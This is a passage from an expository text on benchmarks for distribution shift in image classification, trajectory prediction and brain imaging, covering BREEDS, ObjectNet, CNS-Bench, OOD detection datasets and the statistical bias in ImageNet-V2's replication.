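Newer architectures have not closed the gap when trained from scratch. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained five networks from scratch and found that accuracy fell by 29 to 37 points on Living-17 and by 33 to 39 on Non-living-26. ConvNeXt-T, the most recent of the five designs, fell from 89.4% to 57.3% on Living-17, much like the ResNet-50 of 2020.

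The training method seems to matter more. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports results for classifiers built from diffusion models, which learn to generate images of each class. When trained from scratch, these classifiers had higher target accuracy than the 2020 networks with the same source accuracy. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17.

Pretrained models score far higher. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven, which reached roughly 80 to 94% on the Living-17 target. In *CHiLS*, Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, on the BREEDS tasks, giving it only the names of the superclasses. It scored 91.1% on Living-17, 79.8% on Non-living-26, 77.5% on Entity-13 and 70.3% on Entity-30. CLIP's scores are averages over ordinary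 photographs, sketches and corrupted images. CLIP had trained on neither side of the split, so its scores don't measure a drop from source to target.

In most cases the target subclasses were not new to the models, so these scores don't show that the problem is largely solved, even for Living-17. Four of the seven models in the fine-tuning study had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet that also contains polar and brown bears. Another had trained on the ordinary ImageNet images without their labels. The remaining two were versions of CLIP, whose training images came from the web and surely include every common kind of bear.

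In one experiment, Su and colleagues kept the unseen subclasses out of pretraining. They divided ImageNet-21k into 25 broad categories, trained on subclasses from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested on subclasses found only in ImageNet-21k. A network pretrained on the standard 1,000 classes had essentially the same accuracy gap as one trained from scratch, about 30 points. This suggests that exposure to the target subclasses explains much of pretrained models' success on Living-17. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the pretraining sets also differed in size and the tasks were not the same.

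Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, provide indirect support. On ten shifts, including Living-17 and Entity-30, they compared training only the last layer of a pretrained model with training the whole model. Training the whole model raised average source accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered average target accuracy from 66% to 59%. They attribute the drop in target accuracy to the loss of useful pretrained features, and suggest that such features can come from pretraining data that cover both source and target.

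A pretrained model's target score still measures how well it recognises polar bears, but no longer how well it handles a kind of bear it has never seen. To measure that, the builder also has to exclude the target subclasses from pretraining, which is seldom possible when someone else trained the model on web data.

### The same method for traffic

The method also works for data without classes. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, applied it to trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where vehicles and other road users will move. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios from one large driving dataset and divided them with two functions:

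- *c* describes each scenario, for example by a number
- *f* uses that description to assign the scenario to the "seen" part, for training and validation, or the "unseen" part, for testing

Replacing *c* creates a new benchmark without new recordings, and Navarro and colleagues built three this way. EgoSafeShift scores each scenario by how much danger the vehicle has to anticipate and holds out the top 15%. Environments turns each road map into a graph, clusters the graphs and holds out the most distinct clusters. BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the vehicle's behaviour and holds out the scenarios with the most. It also removes these road users from the test scenarios, which ideally would not change the forecast.

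The control is a random split of the same scenarios. The table gives the distance in metres between the true final position and the nearest of six predictions, first on seen and then on unseen scenarios. Wayformer is one of four established models in the study. The naive predictor uses only the vehicle's own past movement, not the map or other road users.

| Split | Wayformer | Naive predictor |
|---|---|---|
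| Random | 2.31 → 2.33 (+0.9%) | 10.56 → 10.69 (+1.2%) |
| BackgroundAgents | 2.43 → 2.94 (+21.3%) | 11.36 → 12.76 (+12.3%) |
| EgoSafeShift | 2.11 → 2.36 (+11.5%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (+3.0%) |
| Environments | 2.72 → 2.93 (+8.0%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−4.6%) |

The random split barely increased error, so the larger errors elsewhere come from the choice of held-out scenarios or from changes made to them. The splits also exposed different weaknesses. Averaged over all five models, the rate of predicted collisions rose by 26% on EgoSafeShift but fell on the other two benchmarks.

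Navarro and colleagues argue that re-splitting keeps the format and quality of the scenarios constant, "making the induced shift the only variation". The naive predictor's results cast doubt on this. That model never sees other road users, so removing them cannot affect it, yet its error rose by 12% on BackgroundAgents. The vehicle's own movements must have been harder to predict in the crowded scenarios, which probably explains part of Wayformer's 21% increase as well.

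The Environments split is biased in the opposite direction. Its held-out roads are mostly long, straight corridors, and the naive predictor did better on them. Wayformer did 8% worse despite the easier roads, so that figure probably understates the effect of unfamiliarity.

BREEDS largely avoids this problem because it assigns subclasses to source and target at random. ControlledShifts holds out extremes or distinct clusters, which may well be harder or easier than the rest. Correcting for this requires the comparison in the formula above, which means training a second model on data that include scenarios of the held-out kind and testing both models on the same held-out scenarios. Navarro and colleagues trained models on the random split, but compared their errors on a random test set instead of the held-out scenarios.

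### Differences that remain within one dataset

Even a random split cannot remove every artefact from BREEDS. ImageNet's builders searched the web separately for each class, so each class has its own typical backgrounds and styles of photography. Polar bears, for example, mostly appear on snow or ice. Splitting by subclass therefore changes the backgrounds as well as the objects. Randomisation makes it unlikely that the target as a whole is darker or more cluttered than the source, but the new subclasses may still have backgrounds that the model rarely or never saw in training.

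Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to state this precisely. They describe an image by core features *x*, which determine its label *y*, and by attributes *a*, such as the background, which do not. Living-17 is a case of what they call attribute generalisation, in which some attributes never occur with a class in training but do occur in the test:

P_train(*a* | *y*, *x*) = 0 and P_test(*a* | *y*, *x*) > 0

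Yang and colleagues could list the attributes for most of their other datasets but not for Living-17, because ImageNet's labels cover the species in an image but not attributes such as snow.

Whether the snow behind polar bears counts as an artefact depends on the question. A classifier meant to recognise new kinds of bear in the wild will encounter polar bears on snow, so the snow is part of the intended shift. But if a species appears mostly in zoos because of what a search engine returned, the zoo background is an artefact. In either case, the networks did fail on new subclasses as they appear in ImageNet, but we can't tell from the drop alone how much of the failure comes from the animals' appearance.

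Image quality is a less likely cause. Su and colleagues corrupted photographs of familiar subclasses until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy on them as it did on unseen subclasses. On Living-17, its average confidence fell by 19.0 points on the corrupted photographs but by only 8.9 on the unseen subclasses. If the photographs of unseen subclasses had simply been blurrier or noisier, we would expect a larger drop in confidence.

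Grouping classes can also introduce artefacts. In Entity-30, the source examples of "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the target examples are buckeyes, acorns and two classes of corn. The target examples of "footwear" include knee pads. A network that doesn't classify an acorn as "fruit" may still recognise the acorn, and its error may come only from how the benchmark defines "fruit".

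CLIP's results suggest that such groupings matter. When Novack and colleagues had it choose among subclass names instead of superclass names, then converted its answer to the superclass, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.9% on Entity-30 but only from 91.1% to 93.8% on Living-17. The photographs were the same, so many of CLIP's errors on Entity-30 came from the broad names. Living-17 has narrower categories, which makes it the safer test of recognition. The small human drop on Entity-30 shows that its groups usually make sense to people, though a few may not, since the drop is an average.

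The size of the drop also depends on how many subclasses the network sees in training. Su and colleagues trained networks to recognise 25 biological orders in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, using 3,427 species, and tested them on another 3,427. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points. In Living-17, the source has only two subclasses per class, so it shows much less of the variation within each class. The 34-point drop therefore reflects generalisation from very few kinds of example, and a model trained on a more varied collection could lose much less.

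A split can only test variation that the dataset already contains. ImageNet has no photographs from cameras invented after it was collected, and the scenarios behind ControlledShifts lack the weather records needed to hold out rain. Builders can combine a split with a second dataset. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) does this by testing models on familiar and new BREEDS subclasses within ImageNet-V2. Both groups share ImageNet-V2's collection procedure, so comparing them isolates the change of subclass better than comparing across the two datasets would.

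## Collecting or generating data so that one factor varies

Existing datasets seldom include images of chairs lying on their sides in a bathroom, so a benchmark builder who wants them has to ask someone to take photographs or generate the images. Either way, the builder can set the factor of interest before the image exists, much as an experimenter assigns treatments to patients.

### Household objects in assigned positions

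Photographs on the web mostly show objects in typical places and positions, because people upload pictures they want to share. To break this link, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by hiring workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera angles.

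Workers saw the object's name but no picture of it, because a picture would have steered them towards similar-looking objects. An animated box on the phone's screen showed the required position, which workers could match to within about 20 degrees.

Workers took 95,824 photographs (5,982 workers took part), and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. They rejected photographs of screens, which many workers took when they didn't own the object, and photographs from centralised workplaces, where many workers' photographs would have had the same backgrounds. The people checking the images kept any that did not clearly break the rules, even if they were hard to recognise, so that the checks would not make the dataset easier.

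ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). The networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes.

Barbu and colleagues attribute this drop to the random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but the design supports only part of that claim. Within ObjectNet, each worker was assigned at random to photograph a chair in, say, the kitchen or the bedroom, so a consistent difference in accuracy between rooms is probably an effect of the room. But moving from ImageNet to ObjectNet also changes the photographers, the cameras, the objects and perhaps the amount of clutter. A control set in which the same workers photographed the same objects in their usual places and positions could have separated these effects, but ObjectNet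 doesn't have one.

The evidence for the claim is therefore indirect. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms by the accuracy of one network, ResNet-152, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across all classes. The gap between the best and worst ranks was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

Ranking the rooms by their results exaggerates the gap, however. Each class has only about 40 photographs per room. Suppose the room made no difference and ResNet-152 had the same 29% accuracy in every room, which was its overall score. Luck alone would still separate the best and worst of the four rooms by about 15 points on average:

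expected gap ≈ 2.06 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.15

Here 2.06 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of four random draws from a normal distribution. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. Both figures are somewhat too high, because scores vary less for classes that are much easier or harder than others. Even so, much of the reported gap between rooms could be noise. Ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

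Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. They expected larger gains if the difficulty came from the particular look of the photographs, because 8 images per class had added about 37 points on other datasets. But small or partly hidden objects could also limit the gain from retraining one layer, and the 21-point gain with 64 photographs per class is about half of the original drop.

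### Cropping to the labelled object

Clutter is the most closely studied alternative explanation. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. If a photograph labelled "banana" shows a banana on a table, a network that answers "table" is marked wrong, although it may have recognised the table. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes and tested six networks on the contents of the boxes. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

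*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) gives two estimates of the overall gain from cropping. Scores on cropped images were 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, but 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own scores for whole photographs. The original code was not available, and Borji's whole-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered versions of each image. The larger estimate is the better measure of the effect of cropping because it compares results from the same code. The smaller one combines the gain from cropping with the loss from a weaker testing procedure.

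A gain of 10 to 15 points would leave 25 to 35 points of the original drop. Borji also concludes that even if cropping added as much as 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

We can't attribute all of the recovered points to a collection artefact. Cropping removes the other objects, but it also makes the labelled object larger and cuts away most of the background, which Barbu and colleagues had varied on purpose. The comparison is between cropped ObjectNet photographs and whole ImageNet photographs, which might also be easier to classify after cropping. Borji didn't count the objects in either dataset, and he acknowledges in his 2020 paper that the extra clutter is an impression. Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as "not particularly cluttered".

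Borji also found some wrong labels and many objects that he could barely recognise. These problems probably account for only a small part of the drop, since seven people tested by Barbu and colleagues were about 95% accurate. The people had an easier task, though, because they only had to report which objects were in the scene.

Researchers still use ObjectNet, usually without the boxes. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, crops every photograph to its centre, wherever the object is, and accepts any ImageNet label that matches the ObjectNet class. The drop of 40 to 45 points was measured on networks from 2012 to 2018 trained only on ImageNet, so it shouldn't be quoted for current models. As *LAION-C* (2025) points out, test sets of this generation were designed to differ from ImageNet, while many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images.

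Those collections could also include the ObjectNet photographs, which would hide a drop in accuracy. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues forbid training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around every photograph so that people can recognise copies in other datasets. Testers must remove the border before testing.

### The same people on every scanner

The chairs photographed in kitchens for ObjectNet are generally not the ones photographed in bedrooms, so the dataset relies on large numbers of objects to even out the differences between them. Recording the same object under every condition removes those differences. *OOWL500* (2021) does this with drones, which photograph each object from a set of views.

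In medical imaging, this is called a travelling-subject design. Yamashita and colleagues scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites to help interpret a much larger dataset. That dataset held brain scans of 805 people from nine sites, including patients with depression, schizophrenia, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder. For each person, the researchers calculated 35,778 connections, each measuring how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. More than 30% of the connections differed significantly between sites.

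To separate the effect of the scanners from that of the participants, Yamashita and colleagues fitted two equations together, one for the people in the database and one for the travellers:

participant's connection = average + scanner + sampling + disorder + noise

traveller's connection = average + scanner + person + noise

"Scanner" is the effect of a site's equipment and settings, and "sampling" is the effect of which people the site recruited. The scanner term is the same in both equations. Every traveller visited every site, so comparing sites cancels out the differences between travellers and isolates the scanner term. Subtracting it from the differences between sites in the main database leaves the sampling term.

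The typical sizes of these effects, 0.041 for scanners and 0.027 for the sampling of healthy people, are standard deviations. If the two effects are independent, their variances add up, and the scanner accounts for about 70% of the variance between sites among healthy people:

0.041² / (0.041² + 0.027²) ≈ 0.70

Differences between individual travellers were larger than either, at 0.066, which is why it helps so much to scan the same people everywhere.

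The pattern associated with depression also had a correlation of 0.31 with the scanner pattern of one site, Showa University, so a classifier trained on the pooled data could partly confuse depression with scanner effects. The largest cause of scanner differences was the direction of phase encoding, a setting that affects how the image is distorted, which mattered more than the manufacturer, the coil or the scanner model. Hospitals can agree on a setting more easily than they can buy the same machine.

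Subtracting the estimated scanner effects from the main database reduced this bias by only 29%. The sampling differences need a different remedy. A model in which each site recruits from its own subpopulation fitted these differences better than one in which all sites draw from a common population. If that model is right, recruiting more people at the same few sites will not make the data representative, and researchers will need to add sites. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only six sites.

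The assumption that scanner and person do not interact may also fail here. The travellers were healthy men aged 24 to 32, whereas the depressed patients had an average age of 43 and about half were women. If a scanner distorts older brains differently, the estimated effects of sampling or illness will include some of that distortion. The design also cannot separate effects from each other when they occur at only one site. All the autistic participants came from Showa University, so the estimated effect of autism includes anything unusual about how that site recruited them. *Human Brain MRI Project*, by Tanaka, Koike and Hayashi, describes a larger travelling dataset, with 648 scanning sessions of 75 healthy people at 14 sites.

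### Images made to order

Photographs of the same dog in different depths of snow will also differ in other ways, such as the dog's pose. An image generator can come close to changing only the snow. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) contains 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The images vary in 14 factors, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and pencil sketch, each at five levels of severity plus an unchanged version.

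A simple approach would be to ask the generator for "a dog" and then for "a dog in snow". But the second prompt may produce a different dog in a different pose, and it gives no control over the amount of snow. Dünkel and colleagues instead trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights for every combination of class and factor. The adjustments push its output from "dog" towards "dog in snow", and a number *s* sets how strongly they apply:

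adjusted weights = original weights + *s* × adjustments

At *s* = 0 the image is unchanged, and as *s* increases, more snow appears. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The adjustments stay off for the first quarter of the steps, when the overall layout forms, so the dog largely keeps its shape and position. A classifier's failure point for an image is the smallest *s* at which it gets that image wrong.

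When the adjustment is strong, the object sometimes disappears from the generated image. Keeping such images would count the generator's failures as the classifier's. But a strict filter also discards images that are difficult but correct, which makes classifiers look more robust. Dünkel and colleagues discard an image if it fails two of four automatic checks, which they tuned on a sample of images they had labelled by hand. Two of the checks measure how well the image matches a text description of its class, with and without the snow. The other two measure how much the image still resembles the unchanged version.

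| Filter | Failed images removed | Good images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching only | 90% | 36% |
| All four checks | 88% | 12% |

The models used for the checks had not been trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk of keeping only images that are easy for ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell about as much on images selected by the combined filter as on images sorted by hand, but it fell less when images were selected by text matching alone. In a separate human check, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

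The results support varying severity continuously. ViT was more robust than the other networks to a light painting style but less robust to a strong one, so a test at a single level could have ranked it either first or much lower.

The generator introduces artefacts of its own. One is that generated images differ from real ones. With ordinary prompts, ResNet-50 classified only 68% of the unchanged images correctly. Dünkel and colleagues raised this to 74% by learning a description of each class from ImageNet photographs instead of using its name. They measure the drop in accuracy from unchanged generated images, so the difference between generated and real images cancels out if it is constant, but not if, for example, generated snow looks less realistic than a generated lawn.

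The adjustments can also change more than the intended factor. The generator learned what "dog in snow" looks like from pictures on the web, where snow may appear more often with certain breeds, coats or lighting, so these can change too as *s* increases. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that a failure cannot always be attributed to the intended factor alone. The correct label can also become ambiguous. With cartoon style, many networks failed abruptly at *s* = 1.5, possibly because ImageNet has a class called "comic book", which is not obviously a wrong answer for a dog drawn in that style.

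A comparison with real weather leaves it unclear how realistic the generated weather is. A ResNet-50 was trained on photographs from OOD-CV, a benchmark with real examples of snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy on the generated images was about 95% up to *s* = 1.5 and declined after that, but it still did better on them than on the real bad-weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise, in which case the generated images would better isolate the effect of weather. The generated weather may also be easier to see through than real weather.

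Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, avoid the difference between real and generated images by generating the training data too. Their generator turns each point in an abstract space into an image. They train a classifier on images from one region of this space, test it on images from another, and define the intensity of the shift by how little the regions overlap:

intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap / size of the test region)

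Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, although the images looked almost the same to people. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference to robustness. This design keeps the collection procedure constant and makes the size of the shift measurable. But because the regions have no everyday meaning, it is impossible to tell which property of the images caused the drop. With rendered scenes, such as those in *MAPS* (2026), the builder has named controls over a 3D scene, but the images are somewhat less realistic.

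### Telling new classes from new styles

Controlled data matter even more when the task is to detect the shift itself. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a familiarity score and flags images that score below a threshold. Often the aim is to detect semantic shift, meaning objects from classes that were not in the classifier's training data. The usual test mixes ImageNet images with images of other classes from another dataset. A detector can then do well by picking up differences in how the two datasets look, even if it cannot tell whether an object's class is new.

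Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, removed most of this confound by taking the new classes from ImageNet-21k, so that they share a collection procedure with the 1,000 standard classes. The difficulty was making sure that the new classes really were new. They excluded:

- categories above or below a standard class in the WordNet hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream
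- all living things, because WordNet's categories for them overlap in ways the hierarchy doesn't record ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle)
- classes so close to the standard ones that a classifier could reasonably treat them as more of the same, as a classifier that separates only dogs from vehicles might treat a cat
- classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins

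The last step took 20 hours of manual work, followed by a six-hour check for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors and averaged the results over 13 networks. The baseline, maximum softmax probability, uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The table gives the AUC for the baseline and four newer methods, where 50% is chance. OpenImage-O contains images of new classes from a different source, and ImageNet-R contains familiar ImageNet classes as illustrations, sculptures and other renditions.

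| Detector | ImageNet vs. OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

The best new method beat the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no method beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, a good detector of new classes should rate the renditions as more familiar than the new objects and score well above 50. Every method scored below 50, so they tended to rate a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer methods did this more than the baseline.

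The new classes in the two datasets also differ, so the first two columns alone do not prove that collection differences produced the earlier gains. Two further experiments make that explanation more convincing. Yang and colleagues grouped images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by their visual distance from the nearest ImageNet image. At the same distance, three newer detectors (ViM, Energy and ReAct) still flagged the renditions in ImageNet-R more readily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

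They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes and so should give a detector no basis for rating some images as more familiar than others. The detectors still rated blurred images as unfamiliar, and noisy images and renditions as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD the detectors performed at about chance, which suggests that its images have no simple visual difference from ImageNet that a detector could use.

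Sensitivity to style can be useful, because if a classifier fails on sketches, its users may want a warning whether or not the class is new. But when Yang and colleagues scored the detectors on finding images that the classifier got wrong, the baseline scored 86.9 on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, and none of the newer methods scored above 84.8.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) varies class and style separately. Its ImageNet-X dataset splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 familiar and 500 new ones, with closely related classes divided between the two groups. For example, Dalmatians are familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs are new. ImageNet-FS-X keeps this split but adds images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-C (corrupted images) to both groups, so a detector can't use style to tell familiar classes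 from new ones.

For nine detectors based on CLIP, adding the other styles lowered the AUC by 4 to 7 points but barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.90). The choice of new classes mattered more. NegLabel had the highest AUC of the nine (94.8) on the conventional test, where the new classes come from other datasets, but came eighth on ImageNet-X (72.2). This drop in rank has at least two possible causes, because ImageNet-X both removes the difference between datasets and makes the new classes much more similar to the familiar ones. CLIP had also probably seen many of the "new" classes in its web training images.

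Noda and colleagues applied the same design to photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, with new species as the semantic shift and new camera locations as the covariate shift. NegLabel again ranked first, but NegPrompt, the top method on both ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, ranked last.

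## Matching a new test set to an old one

A dataset replication aims to change only the examples in a test set, unlike ObjectNet and CNS-Bench, which vary chosen factors. Researchers repeat the procedure that produced the old test set to collect new examples, then test existing models on them. If the models score lower, one explanation is that years of reusing the old set have tuned them to its particular examples. That conclusion holds only if the new examples are as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to achieve.

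### Building ImageNet-V2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, replicated ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images on which most papers report accuracy. Nearly all of these images came from Flickr, so the team searched Flickr for the names of each class. They chose photographs from just after ImageNet's collection period, because ImageNet might have used up the best earlier ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet, and so favour images that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

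Many candidate images didn't show the right object, so workers on Mechanical Turk checked them. The workers saw grids of 48 images with the name and definition of a class, and ticked the images that showed an object of that class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency, so an image ticked by seven of ten workers has a selection frequency of 0.7. A low selection frequency usually means that the image is confusing or the label is wrong.

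ImageNet's builders had filtered their candidates by similar votes, but they didn't publish the threshold for each class, and nobody could reassemble their workers several years later. Recht and colleagues instead mixed some of ImageNet's validation images into every grid to measure how often the new workers selected them. They then chose candidates whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old images. This is an example of statistic matching, which means choosing or reweighting new examples so that some measured property has the same distribution as in the old dataset.

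They matched each class separately:

1. Sort the old images of the class into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on).
2. Calculate the share of old images in each bin.
3. Draw ten candidates at random in the same proportions.

If 40% of the old goldfish images fall between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish images come from that bin. Classes need separate treatment because some are much easier to recognise than others. Workers nearly always recognised African elephants, but they often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. When a bin ran out of candidates, Recht and colleagues drew from the next higher one. This affected 0.8% of the images and made the new set slightly easier.

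Finally, they compared every new image with old ones by eye and replaced those that were wrong or clearly different in kind. In one version, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The review took 33 rounds and raised the accuracy of a ResNet model by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop in accuracy that followed.

The finished set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old images. By this measure it should have been slightly easier than the original. But accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and chance could explain only about one point of that drop. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%.

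Recht and colleagues also built two other test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the candidates | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Models did better on images with higher selection frequencies. But they did worse on the images in the middle row than on ImageNet, even though those images have a much higher selection frequency than ImageNet's 0.71. This suggests that a given selection frequency did not mean the same thing for a Flickr candidate as for an ImageNet image.

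### The same votes for different images

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found an error in the matching that could produce such a difference. They estimate that it accounts for most of the drop.

They compare statistic matching to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where the new patients should have the same ages as the original ones. Matching on age is safe because doctors know each patient's age exactly. Measured selection frequency is noisy, like a single blood pressure reading. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and ten workers provide only an estimate. That estimate is right on average, but for an image with a true frequency of 0.7 it is typically off by about 0.14.

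Such errors don't cancel out over thousands of images. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone who wants to match B to A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time, as about one fair coin in a thousand will. The chosen coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they are still fair, so about half of their next ten flips will be tails. Nobody can detect this from the first ten flips, because those flips were used to choose the coins.

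Similarly, an image with seven votes out of ten might have a true frequency of 0.6 and have been shown to generous workers, or a true frequency of 0.8 and have been shown to strict ones. Which is more likely depends on the pool the image came from. The Flickr candidates included many poor images, so a candidate with seven votes was more likely to have had generous workers, whereas ImageNet's builders had already removed most of their poor images. A candidate that matches an ImageNet image on measured frequency will therefore tend to have a lower true frequency, and models will be more likely to misclassify it.

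### The size of the error in a simple model

Engstrom and colleagues work out the effect for a simple case. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency. They assume that *s* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(*a*, *b*) is proportional to *s*^(*a*−1) × (1−*s*)^(*b*−1), and its average is *a*/(*a*+*b*). In the model,

- the candidates follow Beta(*a*, *b*)
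- the ImageNet images follow Beta(*a*+1, *b*), which puts more weight on high frequencies

The second density is proportional to the first multiplied by *s*, so if the builder knew *s* exactly, they could reproduce ImageNet's distribution by accepting each candidate with probability proportional to *s*.

The builder knows only that *k* of *n* workers ticked the image. To match the distribution of votes, the builder accepts a candidate in proportion to how much more common its count *k* is in ImageNet than among the candidates. Averaging over the possible values of *s* gives the probability of *k* votes for a candidate:

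P(*k* | candidate) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*a*+*k*, *b*+*n*−*k*) / B(*a*, *b*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers from *n*, and B is the beta function. For an ImageNet image, *a*+1 replaces *a*. Since B(*x*+1, *y*) / B(*x*, *y*) = *x*/(*x*+*y*), most of the terms cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

P(*k* | ImageNet) / P(*k* | candidate) = [(*a*+*b*)/*a*] × [(*a*+*k*)/(*n*+*a*+*b*)]

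Only *k* differs between images, so the chance of acceptance is proportional to *a* + *k*. An image with true frequency *s* receives *ns* votes on average, which makes its average chance of acceptance proportional to *a* + *ns*. Multiplying this by the candidates' density gives the distribution of the matched set:

matched density ∝ (*a* + *ns*) × *s*^(*a*−1) × (1−*s*)^(*b*−1)

The part with *a* has the shape of the candidates' distribution, and the part with *ns* has the shape of ImageNet's. Scaling the total to 1 gives

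matched set = [*n*/(*n*+*a*+*b*)] × ImageNet + [(*a*+*b*)/(*n*+*a*+*b*)] × candidates

The matched set is a mixture of the distribution the builder wanted and the one the builder started with. Using more workers brings it closer to ImageNet, but no finite number makes it match exactly.

Dividing *a* + *ns* by *n* shows why. The chance of acceptance should be proportional to *s*, but is proportional to *s* + *a*/*n*. The extra *a*/*n* matters most for images with a low *s*. With *a* = 2 and ten workers, it equals 0.2. An image with a true frequency of 0.9 should be nine times as likely to enter the set as one with 0.1, but is only about 3.7 times as likely (1.1/0.3).

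Now let *a* and *b* both equal 2. An image with seven votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 10/15 = 0.667 if it comes from ImageNet and 9/14 = 0.643 if it comes from the candidates. Over the whole set, the averages are:

| Set | Average true frequency |
|---|---|
| Candidates before matching | 0.500 |
| Matched with 10 workers per image | 0.571 |
| Matched with 40 workers per image | 0.591 |
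| ImageNet (the target) | 0.600 |

The votes used for matching would average 0.600 in both matched sets, so the builder would see nothing wrong. But a classifier whose chance of being right on any image equals the image's true frequency would score 60.0% on ImageNet and 57.1% on the set matched with ten workers. This drop of 2.9 points comes entirely from the matching, since the classifier does equally well on old and new images of the same true frequency.

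The direction of the error depends on the candidate pool. If the candidates were better than the old images, the same procedure would make the new set too easy and could hide a real drop in accuracy.

### Counting the votes again

To find out whether this had happened to ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes. Each of their grids contained 10 old images of a class, 10 from ImageNet-V2, 22 other Flickr images and 6 images of other classes to check that the workers were paying attention. Forty workers judged each grid.

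| Average selection frequency | Original votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73% | 80.7% |

With the new votes, ImageNet-V2's apparent lead of 2 points became a deficit of 4.5. The coin example predicts such a drop, because the new votes were not used to choose the images.

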